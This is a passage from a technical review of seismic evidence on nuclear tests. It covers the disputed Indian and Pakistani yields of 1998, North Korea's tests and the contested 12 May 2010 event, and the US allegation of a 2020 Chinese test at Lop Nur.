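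The estimates for Pakistan are less certain than their narrow ranges suggest. For a magnitude of 4.6, the Semipalatinsk formula gives 1.6 kilotons, not 10. A network in Kyrgyzstan measured a magnitude of 4.8 for the 28 May explosion, according to UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests*, and using the Nevada constant with that magnitude gives 10 kilotons. Van der Vink and colleagues may have assumed that Pakistani rock carries P waves poorly, but they do not explain their figure. If the rock carries them well, Pakistan's claims were even more inflated.

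### India's reply

Scientists at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), which designed the devices, defended a combined yield of about 58 kilotons. They argued that the foreign seismologists had used too low a magnitude and the wrong constants.

Sikka and colleagues argued that interference between the two large explosions affected the measured magnitude. The shafts lay on an east–west line, so waves from both would reach a station due north at the same time and add together. At a station to the east or west, one set of waves would arrive slightly late, so its crests would partly overlap the other's troughs and the measured amplitude would drop. After correcting for this, they got a magnitude of 5.39.

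They also said that the rock at Pokhran was unlike that at Shagan River, and used a formula of their own, mb = 4.04 + 0.77 log10(Y). Combining each magnitude with each set of constants shows how much each argument contributes:

| Magnitude | Semipalatinsk constants (4.45, 0.75) | BARC's constants (4.04, 0.77) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (prototype data centre) | 5 kt | 18 kt |
| 5.2 (US Geological Survey) | 10 kt | 32 kt |
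| 5.39 (BARC) | 18 kt | 57 kt |

India therefore has to be right about both. If only one correction holds, the total is still far below 55 kilotons.

BARC's interference correction of 0.2 to 0.4 magnitude units looks much too large. The travel-time figures that Kvaerna lists for distant stations imply that the two sets of waves arrived at most about 0.07 seconds apart. *What Are the Real Yields of India's Test?* (Sublette, 2001), a long review of the dispute, puts the greatest delay at 0.2 seconds, the time a P wave takes to cross a kilometre of surface rock. But waves bound for distant stations leave the source steeply downward, so moving the source a kilometre sideways changes their travel time much less. Most of the energy was at around 1 hertz, where a 0.07-second delay lowers the combined amplitude by less than 3 percent, or about 0.01 magnitude units. Even at 3 hertz, the loss would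 be only about 0.1 units.

The measurements are less clear than the theory. Wallace found no sign that magnitudes depended on direction. Sikka and colleagues reasonably objected that the US data included very few stations to the north, but about 70 in one narrow band of directions to the northwest. A British group then compared the P waves of 11 May with those of India's only earlier test, in 1974, at twelve stations that had recorded both. Sublette reprints the group's data and notes that the four stations closest to due north show an average increase since 1974 of 0.55 magnitude units, compared with 0.28 at the other eight. BARC's theory predicts this pattern, but it rests on only four stations, three of them in Alaska and Canada, and the delay is too short to produce so large a difference.

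BARC's scientists took the slope of their formula from Nevada tests and adjusted the constant until the formula gave the official yield for India's 1974 test, about 13 kilotons at magnitude 4.9. If that test was smaller than officially stated, every yield on the right of the table is too high by the same proportion.

Two former chairmen of India's Atomic Energy Commission have said that the 1974 yield was smaller than announced. According to Sublette, Homi Sethna said in 1996 that it "was much lower than had been stated," and P. K. Iyengar, who had been second-in-command of the test programme, repeatedly gave 8 to 10 kilotons. If the 1974 yield was 8 kilotons, BARC's figure of 57 kilotons falls to 35, even if the interference correction is kept.

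The British group answered BARC in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998 and their relevance* (Douglas, 2001). The magnitude was on average 0.37 higher than in 1974, so the total yield in 1998 was about 3.1 times larger. That is at most 40 kilotons if the 1974 test was 13 kilotons, or 25 if the 1974 test was 8. Douglas estimated 15 to 20 kilotons from surface waves and concluded that the true yield was closer to 20 kilotons than to 60.

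BARC also used surface waves, and estimated 58 kilotons. Neither estimate is very reliable. At Nilore, an open station in Pakistan, the surface waves of 11 May were upside down, as if the ground had collapsed inward instead of being pushed out. *The May 18, 1998 Indian Nuclear Test Seismograms at station NIL* (Walter, Rodgers and colleagues, 2005; the title has the wrong date) attributes this to stress already stored in the rock. The explosion released that stress, producing the equivalent of a magnitude 4.0 earthquake, which dominated the surface waves. Their size at Nilore therefore reflects the stress in the rock more than the yield of the bombs.

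In 2009 BARC's S. K. Sikka added a geological argument, telling Frontline that the thermonuclear device had been in pink granite, below the sandstone and shale that surrounded the 1974 device. The 1998 spectrum resembles those of a French test and an American one in granite, each of about 60 kilotons. His argument may be a fair objection to using Shagan River as the model, but it also undermines BARC's own calibration, since a test in sandstone is a poor reference for one in granite.

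India's total was thus very probably below 55 kilotons. The open data are much less useful for telling whether it was 12 or 30, and the narrowest published ranges are more precise than an uncalibrated site allows. Both sides also had a stake in the estimate, since India wanted a credible hydrogen bomb and many of the American seismologists wanted to show that a test ban was verifiable.

### Doubts inside India

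In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had been project leader for the 1998 tests at the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), said publicly that the thermonuclear device had failed. DRDO had installed the seismic instruments in the shafts and up to 2.5 km away. His article with Ashok Parthasarathi, *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (2009), reports that these instruments gave a yield of 25 kilotons for the fission bomb and a yield far below BARC's prediction for the thermonuclear device.

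DRDO had put this in a 1998 report. DRDO and BARC could not agree at a meeting late that year, so the national security adviser took a "voice vote" with the heads of the armed forces present. The government then backed BARC.

Santhanam also argues that a successful 50-kiloton explosion should have left a crater almost 70 metres across, but there was none, and even the winch frame over the shaft was intact. BARC says it buried the device about 230 metres down to avoid a crater. Sublette calculates that a 43-kiloton explosion would probably have left a crater at a depth of 200 metres but might not have at 250, so the missing crater is weaker evidence of a failed test than it first appears.

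Rajagopala Chidambaram, who had headed the Atomic Energy Commission in 1998, called the controversy "unnecessary" and said the doubts had no scientific basis, according to The Hindu. BARC's best evidence was radioactive debris from boreholes, which it used to calculate a yield of 50 kilotons, give or take 10, for the thermonuclear device alone. But the calculation assumed that debris filled a cavity 40 metres in radius, and the boreholes had reached only 32 metres from the centre. Using 32 metres, Sublette gets about 32 kilotons. BARC has not published the fraction of the bomb's fuel that underwent fission, a more reliable measurement that would reveal details of the design.

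Santhanam and Iyengar, the Indian critics who thought perhaps less than 10 percent of the fusion fuel had burned, had a motive to doubt the test because both wanted India to test again. Jeffrey Lewis notes this in *India's H Bomb Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), but still thinks the device probably failed. He cites press reports that analysts at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, had reached the same conclusion in 1998.

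Santhanam's evidence only partly supports the outside estimates. The 25 kilotons for the fission bomb alone is more than Wallace's total for the whole day. Seismic recordings measure energy and not its source, so they cannot show directly whether any fusion took place, but they do show that the second stage is unlikely to have worked as announced.

### The missing signal of 13 May

The Nilore station is about 740 km north of Pokhran. The University of California, San Diego, installed it as part of the Global Seismographic Network, and FDSN's station directory entry, *NIL* (2000), lists the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology as its parent organization. A Pakistani nuclear institute therefore hosted the best open instrument for watching India's test site. The station's recordings reached the internet in near real time.

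On 11 May the P wave reached Nilore after about 102 seconds, and Kvaerna measured it at 937 times the background noise. Walter and colleagues found that the test's P/S ratio at 6 to 8 hertz was clearly higher than that of a 1995 earthquake about 110 km north of the test site. Baruah, Kumar and Kumar, of an Indian government laboratory, later made a similar comparison with a 2009 earthquake, also using Nilore's recordings (*Discrimination of Explosions and Earthquakes*).

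India said it set off two explosions at 06:51 universal time on 13 May. The Nilore station recorded no matching signal. It was working, since it recorded a magnitude 4.5 event in Java at 07:08.

The absence of a signal sets an upper limit on how large an explosion could have been. A wave 937 times weaker than the one on 11 May would have been about as strong as the noise. The logarithm of 937 is 2.97, so such a wave corresponds to a magnitude of about 5.0 − 2.97, or 2.0. A signal must be somewhat stronger than the noise for an analyst to be confident of noticing it, and Kvaerna calculated with 90 percent confidence that any explosion was no larger than magnitude 2.4. Apart from a small peak from the Java event, the limit stayed below 2.5 for hours around the announced time, so an error of a few minutes in that time would not matter.

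Nilore lowered this limit considerably but hardly changed routine detection. Using only distant stations, Kvaerna could rule out only events of magnitude 2.9 or larger. The threshold for detection at three stations was about 3.5 with or without Nilore, because two other stations still had to detect the event.

Converting magnitude 2.4 to a yield in tons requires an assumption about the rock. The slope-1 formula gives about 9 tons with the Semipalatinsk constant and 22 tons with the Nevada one. India claimed a yield of 800 tons. Van der Vink and colleagues say that Nilore should have recorded anything above about 10 tons, or 100 tons on generous assumptions about the geology.

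Comparing the two days avoids part of this problem, because the waves crossed nearly the same rock on their way to Nilore. Barker's team calculated that any explosion on 13 May was at least 500 times smaller than the total for 11 May, while by India's figures it should have been only about 70 times smaller. The limit in tons still depends on the total for 11 May and on how well the ground around the devices transmitted their energy. India said it had fired at least one of the devices in a sand dune, and loose sand transmits energy poorly. Barker's team raised their limit tenfold in a footnote to allow for this, but Sublette points out that they did not explain the figure.

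| Assumed total for 11 May | Limit for 13 May in similar rock | Limit with a tenfold allowance for sand |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kt (top of Barker's range) | 32 tons | 320 tons |
| 55 kt (India's claim) | 110 tons | 1,100 tons |

Sikka and colleagues used this dependence in their reply. Starting from 60 kilotons for 11 May, they put the detection limit at 100 to 1,000 tons, close to the announced yields. Their arithmetic is sound, but the only limit in the table above 800 tons is the bottom right-hand figure, which assumes both India's disputed total and the full allowance for sand. Another American team, using experience with loose ground in Nevada, put the limit at 100 tons, which implies roughly a threefold allowance. Even with India's total, that allowance gives a limit of only about 330 tons.

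A nuclear explosion probably did occur on 13 May. *Fission Signatures of Tests on Sub-Kiloton Devices* (Attarde, Shukla and colleagues, 1999), a BARC report, describes fission products in borehole samples from the sites of all three small devices. They include zirconium-95, which loses half its radioactivity about every 64 days, so the debris could not be left over from 1974. BARC did not work out yields from these samples, and no outsider has tested them. *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (Physics World, 1998) reported that India had detonated three devices, not five. The recordings do not support such a definite count, because a device that yielded only a few tons would also have left no signal at Nilore.

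Chidambaram drew the opposite conclusion from the missing signal. He told an audience in October 1998 that it exposed the weakness of the treaty's monitoring network (Rediff's *Pokhran II exposes failure of CTBT seismic network, says Chidambaram* (1998)). But the network's designers had aimed only to detect explosions of about a kiloton or larger.

### Nilore before Pakistan's own tests

The station at Nilore stopped transmitting two hours before Pakistan's first test on 28 May. The only source for this appears to be van der Vink and colleagues. Two of the five worked for or advised IRIS, which built the network, so they were well placed to know. They do not say who stopped the transmission or whether the station kept recording.

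An ordinary fault is possible. IDA's log, *Station Details*, lists power failures at Nilore in 2016 and 2017 that the engineers in California could fix only with the local operator's help. But even if the station had failed once a week, the chance of a failure beginning in those two hours would have been about 1 percent. Since a Pakistani nuclear institute ran the site, a deliberate cut-off is much more likely.

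The interruption did not hide the tests. The prototype treaty data centre used recordings from 65 stations for the explosion on 28 May and from 51 for the one on 30 May. The interruption could even have served as a warning to anyone watching the data that morning.

Outsiders lost the ability to check the smaller claims. Pakistan said it had fired five devices on 28 May, but the distant stations could confirm only one combined explosion. A separate shot of a few tons that day could easily have gone undetected. Seismologists also lost a recording of a known Pakistani nuclear test from an open station inside the country, which would have been a valuable reference for judging any later suspicious event.

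Pakistan had no reason to interfere with the Nilore station while it was recording India's tests, but it had an obvious reason two weeks later, when it conducted its own. An open station is therefore most dependable for monitoring its host's neighbours. The figures for Pokhran give an idea of what outsiders lose when a host cuts off a station. Without Nilore, the detection limit there rises from magnitude 2.4 to 2.9, so an explosion about three times as large could go unnoticed.

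## North Korea's tests and the disputed event of 12 May 2010

North Korea hosts no open seismic station, so it could not withhold data by switching one off when it began testing. The nearest permanent open station is MDJ, at Mudanjiang in northeast China, about 370 km north of the test site. MDJ is part of the Global Seismographic Network and has been recording since October 1986. North Korea announced six tests between 2006 and 2017, and the recordings leave no serious doubt that they took place. The dispute is about a much smaller event on 12 May 2010. Scientists made the accusation of testing in this case, unlike in the Kara Sea and Iranian cases, where independent scientists rebutted one.

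### The six announced tests

All six tests took place at Punggye-ri, in the country's northeast. The dates below come from The Asia Business Daily's *No Nuclear Facilities in the Bukpyeonggang Area*, and the magnitudes from the US Geological Survey.

| Date | Magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | 0.6–1.2 kt |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | 2–4 kt |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | 7–14 kt |
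| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | 7–14 kt |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | 14–25 kt |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 100–304 kt |

For the first five tests, the lower yield comes from the Semipalatinsk formula. The higher yield comes from replacing that formula's constant of 4.45 with 4.25, a value for Novaya Zemlya that two seismologists later applied to North Korea. The range for 2017 covers published estimates. *North Korea Stopped Nuclear Testing in 2017* (Starr, 2026) gives 100 to 250 kilotons, and *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap* (2018), which combines satellite radar with seismic data, gives 120 to 304. The Semipalatinsk formula gives about 290 kilotons for magnitude 6.3.

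The 2006 test was the hardest to identify because its yield was probably below a kiloton. Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards of Columbia University identified it in 2007 using recordings from MDJ. They compared it with eight shallow earthquakes within about 200 km of the test site and with four chemical explosions of one or two tons, which other scientists had set off in 1998 to study the rock under a volcano on the Chinese border.

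*Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea* (Kim, Richards and colleagues, 2017) later extended the comparison to 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions, including the first three nuclear tests. Between 6 and 9 hertz, P waves were 3.2 times as strong as S waves for a typical explosion and 0.6 times as strong for a typical earthquake. The comparison classified all 24 events correctly, so one open station was enough to identify even the smallest of the announced tests.

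Seismologists located each later test relative to an earlier one. Within weeks of the 2009 test, Kim had collected recordings of it and the first test from more than 50 stations in China, South Korea and Japan. He compared the travel times of the same waves from the two explosions and found they were about 2.6 km apart. This method gives the spacing of the tests very well but not their position on the map, so analysts used satellite imagery to fix the two 2016 tests under Mount Mantap and placed the others around them. 38 North's *Response to So Gu Kim Regarding Geo-Positioning* (2017) reports that the spacing alone had already linked the first test to the site's east tunnel entrance and the second to its west one.

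Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, stations recorded a second event, of about magnitude 4. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *North Korea’s 2017 Bomb Test Set Off Later Earthquakes, New Analysis Finds* attributes it to rock collapsing into the cavity the bomb had made. The radar study supports this, finding that the mountain had spread sideways by up to 3.5 metres and sunk by half a metre. The collapse also had an unusual waveform. When Dando, Dichiarante and colleagues used recordings of tests, earthquakes and the collapse as templates for cross-correlation in *Investigating the seismicity around the DPRK test site*, the collapse produced the fewest matches.

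### Radioactive xenon in May 2010

Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four air-sampling stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products. The xenon reached 10 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or one radioactive decay every 100 seconds in each cubic metre of air. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012), Lars-Erik De Geer, an atmospheric scientist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, reported that the air had passed over North Korea a few days earlier and concluded from this that the country had conducted a secret nuclear test.

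The argument depended on dating the debris. One kind of xenon from nuclear fission turns into barium-140 within minutes. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days and decays into lanthanum-140, whose half-life is less than two days. Fresh barium contains no lanthanum, but after two days the lanthanum is about 60 percent as radioactive as the barium, and after four days almost 90 percent. The ratio then levels off, so it is useful for dating only in the first week or so. The proportions of longer-lived kinds of xenon provide a second way to date the debris.

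De Geer first proposed two tests, in April and May, of 50 to 200 tons each, as Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* reported. The dates from the two isotope clocks agreed only at the edges of their uncertainties. An official North Korean telegram of 12 May 2010 mentioned a nuclear fusion experiment a month earlier, which suggested to De Geer a way to reconcile the dates. In *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea*, De Geer (2013) settled on 11 May. Wright (2013) modelled the winds in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* and focused on the same date.

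Schaff and colleagues had meanwhile looked for the explosion in MDJ's recordings from the five days De Geer had first suggested, three in April and two in May, using the announced tests as templates. They found nothing and concluded that no well-coupled explosion larger than about a ton had occurred near the test site on those days.

A cavity could have muffled a larger explosion, but probably not enough to hide it. With a decoupling factor of 40, the highest measured in hard rock, a 200-ton test would look like one of 5 tons. A 50-ton test, De Geer's smallest estimate, would look like one of 1.25 tons, which is close to the search's detection limit. That estimate was therefore only just compatible with the missing signal, if North Korea had muffled the test that well.

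### An explosion of three tons?

In *Seismological evidence for a low-yield nuclear test on 12 May 2010* (January 2015), Zhang and Wen reported a tiny seismic event at 00:08:45 universal time on 12 May, nine minutes after the end of the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. They had recordings from several stations in China's Jilin province, 80 to 200 km from the test site. Other scientists could not obtain these recordings.

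Zhang and Wen cross-correlated the recordings with those of announced tests. For each point on a grid of possible locations, they shifted each station's result by the delay expected for an event there, then averaged the results. The signals of a real event line up best at its true location. The best alignment was at a point about 900 metres south and 200 metres west of the 2009 test. To estimate the uncertainty, they scaled down recordings of the 2013 test and added them to the background noise of 12 May 2010, as their *Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test* describes.

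One study estimated the magnitude of the 12 May 2010 event at 1.44, so its signals were about 300 times weaker than those of the 2006 test. The study measured the event's P/S ratios at one station, SMT, which has a borehole sensor 120 km from the test site, and compared them with those of two announced tests and three earthquakes. It concluded that the event was a nuclear explosion with a yield of 2.9 ± 0.8 tons of TNT.

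That yield depends heavily on the assumed depth. Zhang and Wen used the formula

mb = 4.25 + 0.75 log10(Y) − 0.7875 log10(h / 120Y^(1/3))

where Y is the yield in kilotons and h the depth in metres. The last term corrects for an explosion deeper than the usual burial depth, which is 120 metres for one kiloton and about 17 metres for 3 tons. They took h to be 230 metres, from the difference in surface height between a tunnel's entrance and its presumed end. Without the depth term, the same magnitude gives only about 180 kilograms. Kim and colleagues thought the yield would be roughly one ton if the event was an explosion, and could be wrong by a factor of five.

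An explosion this small was hard to reconcile with De Geer's xenon. The arms-control analyst Jeffrey Lewis, in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), considered a secret test a reasonable hypothesis but was not persuaded. One objection, as The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* (2015) explains, was that producing the xenon would have required an explosion of tens of tons. Decoupling in a cavity could explain the difference, since a 50-ton explosion muffled by a factor of 17 looks like one of about 3 tons. But Zhang and Wen's yield estimate would then be wrong, because their formula assumes no cavity.

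According to 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015), satellite images from before and after the event were inconclusive. The first news reports of North Korea's fusion announcement had appeared more than seven hours before the seismic event, so the announcement could not have been about it. De Geer replied on the same website and stood by the claim.

### The case for an earthquake

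Outsiders first had to find their own recordings. Richards said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Nukes or quakes?* that the question was which stations one could get access to. This time, waves from another event had reached MDJ at the same moment and hidden the signal. But a search of the open archive confirmed that the event had occurred, finding it in recordings from the NECESS Array, 127 temporary stations that had operated in northeast China from September 2009 to August 2011.

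Only the nearest NECESS station, NE3C, had a signal good enough for P/S ratios. Kim and colleagues got better recordings from the Dongbei network, which Kin-Yip Chun of the University of Toronto had run near the North Korean border from 2004 to 2011. Chun sent them on request. No set of recordings contained everything they needed:

| Recordings | Could outsiders get them? | Nuclear tests for comparison | Earthquakes for comparison | Event of 12 May 2010 |
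|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDJ | Yes, open archive | 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 | 12 | Hidden by another event |
| SMT in Jilin | No | 2009, 2013 | 3 | Clear enough for P/S ratios |
| Dongbei network | From its operator | 2006, 2009 | None available to Kim and colleagues | Clear at two stations |
| NECESS Array | Yes, open archive | None | 6 | Usable at one station |

Kim and colleagues therefore worked out a rule at MDJ and applied it elsewhere. They chose the four frequencies that best separated the 12 earthquakes from the 12 explosions and combined them into one score:

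D = −7.46 + 12.88 r6 + 4.28 r7 − 26.81 r8 + 40.19 r9

Each r is the logarithm of the P/S ratio at 6, 7, 8 or 9 hertz on the vertical recording. A positive score indicates an explosion and a negative one an earthquake. The average explosion scores about +10 and the average earthquake about −10. The expected error rate is 1.15 percent, or 0.57 percent for a second version that uses all three directions of motion.

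At the Dongbei stations, both versions correctly classified the tests of 2006 and 2009 as explosions, and classified the event of 12 May 2010 as an earthquake. Kim and colleagues then read the P/S values for SMT off Zhang and Wen's published graph and put them into the first version. It correctly classified the two tests and three earthquakes. The disputed event again came out as an earthquake, as did the NE3C recording.

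The disputed event's small size does not easily explain its low P/S ratio, although size might have explained the Kara Sea event's. The four chemical explosions of 1998 were about as small, and all four had higher ratios at MDJ than the disputed event had at the Dongbei stations. Decoupling does not explain the low ratio either, because a muffled explosion usually has a higher ratio than an ordinary one. An explosion near one wall of a cavity might produce more S waves, but the evidence for this is mostly theoretical, apart from a one-ton chemical explosion in Kyrgyzstan in 1960.

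Kim and colleagues also placed the event farther from the tunnels, between about 4 and 10 km southwest of the 2009 test. Cross-correlating the late S-type waves and comparing arrival times gave similar answers. The greater distance would help explain why the treaty's own stations missed the event, because the American seismologists Ford and Walter had calculated that cross-correlation should have found it in the treaty data if it had happened where Zhang and Wen said. But Kim and colleagues admitted that their data were poor. Their timing errors were about six times larger than in their best work on China, and the stations covered only about a third of the directions around the event.

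### Why the dispute is still open

In 2017 the case for an earthquake was stronger. It used about 500 seismograms and a stated criterion, while Zhang and Wen had compared six events at one station and given no objective rule. Zhang and Wen's own measurements also supported an earthquake when judged by such a rule.

The weak point is the assumption that a rule from MDJ works at other stations. Kim and colleagues tested this with the NECESS Array. A rule derived from the array misclassified about half of MDJ's earthquakes as explosions, and the MDJ rule misclassified two of the array's four explosions. They attributed the errors to poor recordings and a shortage of well-identified events, which may be right. But the error rate of about 1 percent applies only to MDJ, where nobody could detect the disputed event. The formula also weights r9, the 9-hertz value, so heavily that an error of 0.1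 in it changes the score by 4.

They wrote that they were not claiming "rigorous evidence" of an earthquake. A surface explosion, or a mine blast fired in stages, might also have a low P/S ratio, and their set of explosions may not have represented these well. They planned to repeat the analysis with earthquakes and explosions recorded by the Dongbei stations themselves.

In April 2025, *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* did this and reached the opposite conclusion. The study used a machine-learning program to find reference events in the Dongbei recordings and checked them against satellite images. It found that the ratios that separate explosions from earthquakes vary with station, magnitude and noise. Its station-by-station analysis classified the May 2010 event as a small explosion within 2 km of the 2009 test.

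The new study corrects the main weakness of the 2017 analysis, so the earthquake interpretation is no longer settled. But the study relies on the same small signal, and its conclusion still requires an explanation of why the treaty stations recorded nothing if the event was so close to the 2009 test. The disagreement is now mostly about method. Both sides have used the Dongbei recordings, and a third group with access to the whole set could check each side's reference events and test which side's rule works better on events that were not used to build it.

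Proof that the event was an explosion would not prove that it was a nuclear test, because a ton of chemical explosive would produce the same seismic signal, and North Korea digs tunnels at this site. The nuclear claim therefore still depends on the xenon. Seismic studies have not shown where the xenon came from, and if the event was an earthquake, there is no known explosion to link to the xenon. An on-site inspection might have settled the question, but the treaty that provides for inspections is not in force, and North Korea has not signed it.

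### About 1,400 earthquakes near the test site

Seismologists now have hundreds of earthquakes at the test site to compare with the disputed event, whereas they had almost none when the argument began. In September 2026 *Science* published a catalogue of 1,399 small earthquakes around Mount Mantap, by Xingli Fan of Chengdu University of Technology and colleagues in China and South Korea. They searched recordings from both countries made between 2008 and May 2025. Phelan (2026) reports in *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines* that some of the stations were only 80 to 200 km from the test site.

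Fan's team found the earthquakes with matched filtering, another name for searching by cross-correlation, and located 955 of them precisely. Jung (2026), in *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults*, reports that only about 60 of the detected earthquakes came before the 2017 test and about 1,330 after it, mostly along two fault zones some 24 km long. The sustained activity began 20 days after the test. The team concluded that repeated explosions had damaged the rock and changed the stress on old faults.

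Aftershocks of a nuclear test normally die away within weeks. According to Starr, these earthquakes became more frequent and released more energy right up to May 2025. Dando and colleagues at NORSAR in Norway found a slightly different pattern in data from two treaty arrays in South Korea and Russia. They counted 48 events in 2023, 33 in 2024 and very few in 2025. The trend may be less steady than the *Science* paper suggests, although the NORSAR method detects only the larger events, and a few quiet months would not rule out a rise over several years.

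A small event near the site is no longer remarkable to those monitoring it, because the area has had about 170 detected earthquakes a year since the 2017 test. Depth often helps distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but it is of little help here because most of these earthquakes were within a kilometre of the surface, where a tester would also put a bomb. According to Metcalfe's *North Korea’s nuclear tests have turned this mountain*, Fan's team warned that earthquakes so long after a test could "blur distinctions between explosion-related and tectonic events".

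The earthquakes are more likely to cause confusion than to hide a test. In the Los Alamos masking study described earlier, an earthquake interfered with detection if it came within 100 seconds of the explosion. At 170 earthquakes a year, the chance of one occurring that close to a randomly timed test is only about 1 in 900. But a three-ton test could now be mistaken for another of these earthquakes.

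The catalogue also gives analysts a way to identify such a test. With hundreds of located earthquakes, they can measure how the P/S ratio varies at each station for waves that start almost at the test site, a measurement Kim and colleagues lacked. Dando and colleagues used recordings from the Russian array to compare the five largest earthquakes with all six nuclear tests, and the ratios separated the two groups in every frequency band. However, those earthquakes were far larger than the event of May 2010, and nobody has shown that the separation holds at magnitude 1.5.

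The catalogue slightly weakens the case for an earthquake in 2010 but does not settle the dispute. CNN Chile's *¿Reactivación de las placas?* reports that the first earthquake the team found was in 2013, after the third test. Kim and colleagues had also searched two years of NECESS recordings for events resembling the one in 2010 and found none. A natural earthquake there in 2010 would have been rare. But matched filtering finds only events that resemble its templates, so it could have missed an isolated earthquake.

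This rarity matters much less than whether Kim and colleagues' score is valid at the Dongbei stations. Before looking at the P/S ratios, they assumed that an earthquake and an explosion were equally likely. If they had assumed that an explosion was ten times as likely, the dividing line in their score would have moved only from 0 to −2.3, and an average earthquake scores −10.

Outsiders need the waveforms as well as the list of events to make full use of the catalogue. Dando and colleagues note that the precise locations published earlier, for at least 20 events, relied on regional stations whose data are not public. The treaty's data centre had listed 109 events within 50 km of the site, and NORSAR found 114 more in treaty recordings that most scientists cannot download. Open stations farther away can still help locate the larger events. *Analyses of Small Seismic Events Around the Underground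 Nuclear Test Site* used recordings made 350 to 600 km away to locate 78 of the earthquakes, all of magnitude 2.5 or above, relative to one another.

North Korea may use another part of the complex for its next test, because the 2017 explosion damaged Mount Mantap so badly that the mountain might no longer contain radioactive gas. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that the detection threshold for cross-correlation rises by up to one magnitude unit for an explosion 4 km or more from the test used as the template. A small test in a new tunnel could therefore be harder to detect than one beside the old tests, even with all the recordings of the past twenty years.

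## The alleged Chinese test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020

The US government says that China secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western region of Xinjiang. The public seismic evidence is a weak signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan. At magnitude 2.75, the event was about 20 times stronger than the disputed one in North Korea in May 2010, but the recordings are worse. Several stations within 200 km of North Korea's test site picked up the 2010 event, whereas the Kazakh station that the US cites is more than 700 km from Lop Nur. That station also belongs to the treaty's monitoring system, so most scientists cannot download its data.

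### The accusation and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The official text is DiNanno (2026), *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, used decoupling to hide them, and conducted "one such yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He gave no yield, time or seismic data for the 2020 test.

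According to Liang, this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. A 2019 State Department report had said only that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in 2018.

President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test its own weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited the alleged Chinese test to explain that phrase. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing. Both governments therefore had a stake in how a very small tremor was interpreted.

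Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said he would help people on social media who were trying to find the event themselves (*Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty*, 2026). He gave the time as 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time, the magnitude as 2.75, and the station as PS23, the test-ban treaty's seismic array at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan.

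Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but "a singular explosion". He said the signal did not look like a mine blast fired in stages and was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". Six days later in Geneva, he called it "a probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

Even if Yeaw is right that the event was an explosion, it was not necessarily nuclear. Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, asked whether the government had intelligence besides the seismic readings, and Yeaw declined to answer. In April, Yeaw (2026) repeated the charge without adding evidence in *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*. Salem (2026) reported in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* that by August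 Yeaw was citing suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations for explosive testing.

### Two small events, twelve seconds apart

The treaty organization made two statements that seemed to conflict. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said that on 22 June 2020 its stations had detected nothing with "the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". On 17 February, once Yeaw had given the time of the alleged test, CTBTO (2026) reported that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. It said the network could identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were "far below that level". It could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

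In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why Floyd did not mention the two events at first. The statements are compatible, since an event can be real but too small to classify. But most people would have understood the first to mean that the sensors had recorded nothing. Floyd was clearer on 23 February, when he told the Conference on Disarmament that the system registers extremely small events but cannot always determine their origin (Floyd, 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*).

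The two events are not in the treaty's reviewed bulletin. According to Kitov, the bulletin lists only one event in the region that day, a larger one at 10:38. Public catalogues that rely on the bulletin would have missed the 09:18 events too.

The CTBTO placed the events near 40.65° north, 89.22° east and 41.08° north, 89.63° east, without giving a margin of error. These points are 59 km apart, and Osugi puts both well over 100 km from the test site. Whether this is a serious problem for the American account depends on how accurately one station can locate an event.

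The two points are about 865 and 880 km from Makanchi, and their directions from the station differ by less than 4 degrees. At that range, an error of 5 degrees would shift a location sideways by about 75 km, so both signals could have come from the same place. The shafts and tunnels that China used in the 1990s lie between these two directions, but about 100 km closer to the station.

The direction to the events fits the test site well, but the distance does not. For either event to have been at the test site, the measured gap between its P and S waves would have to be about 10 seconds too long. That would be a large error for a clear signal, though the S waves of an event this small can be hard to pick out.

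### A P/S ratio from one station

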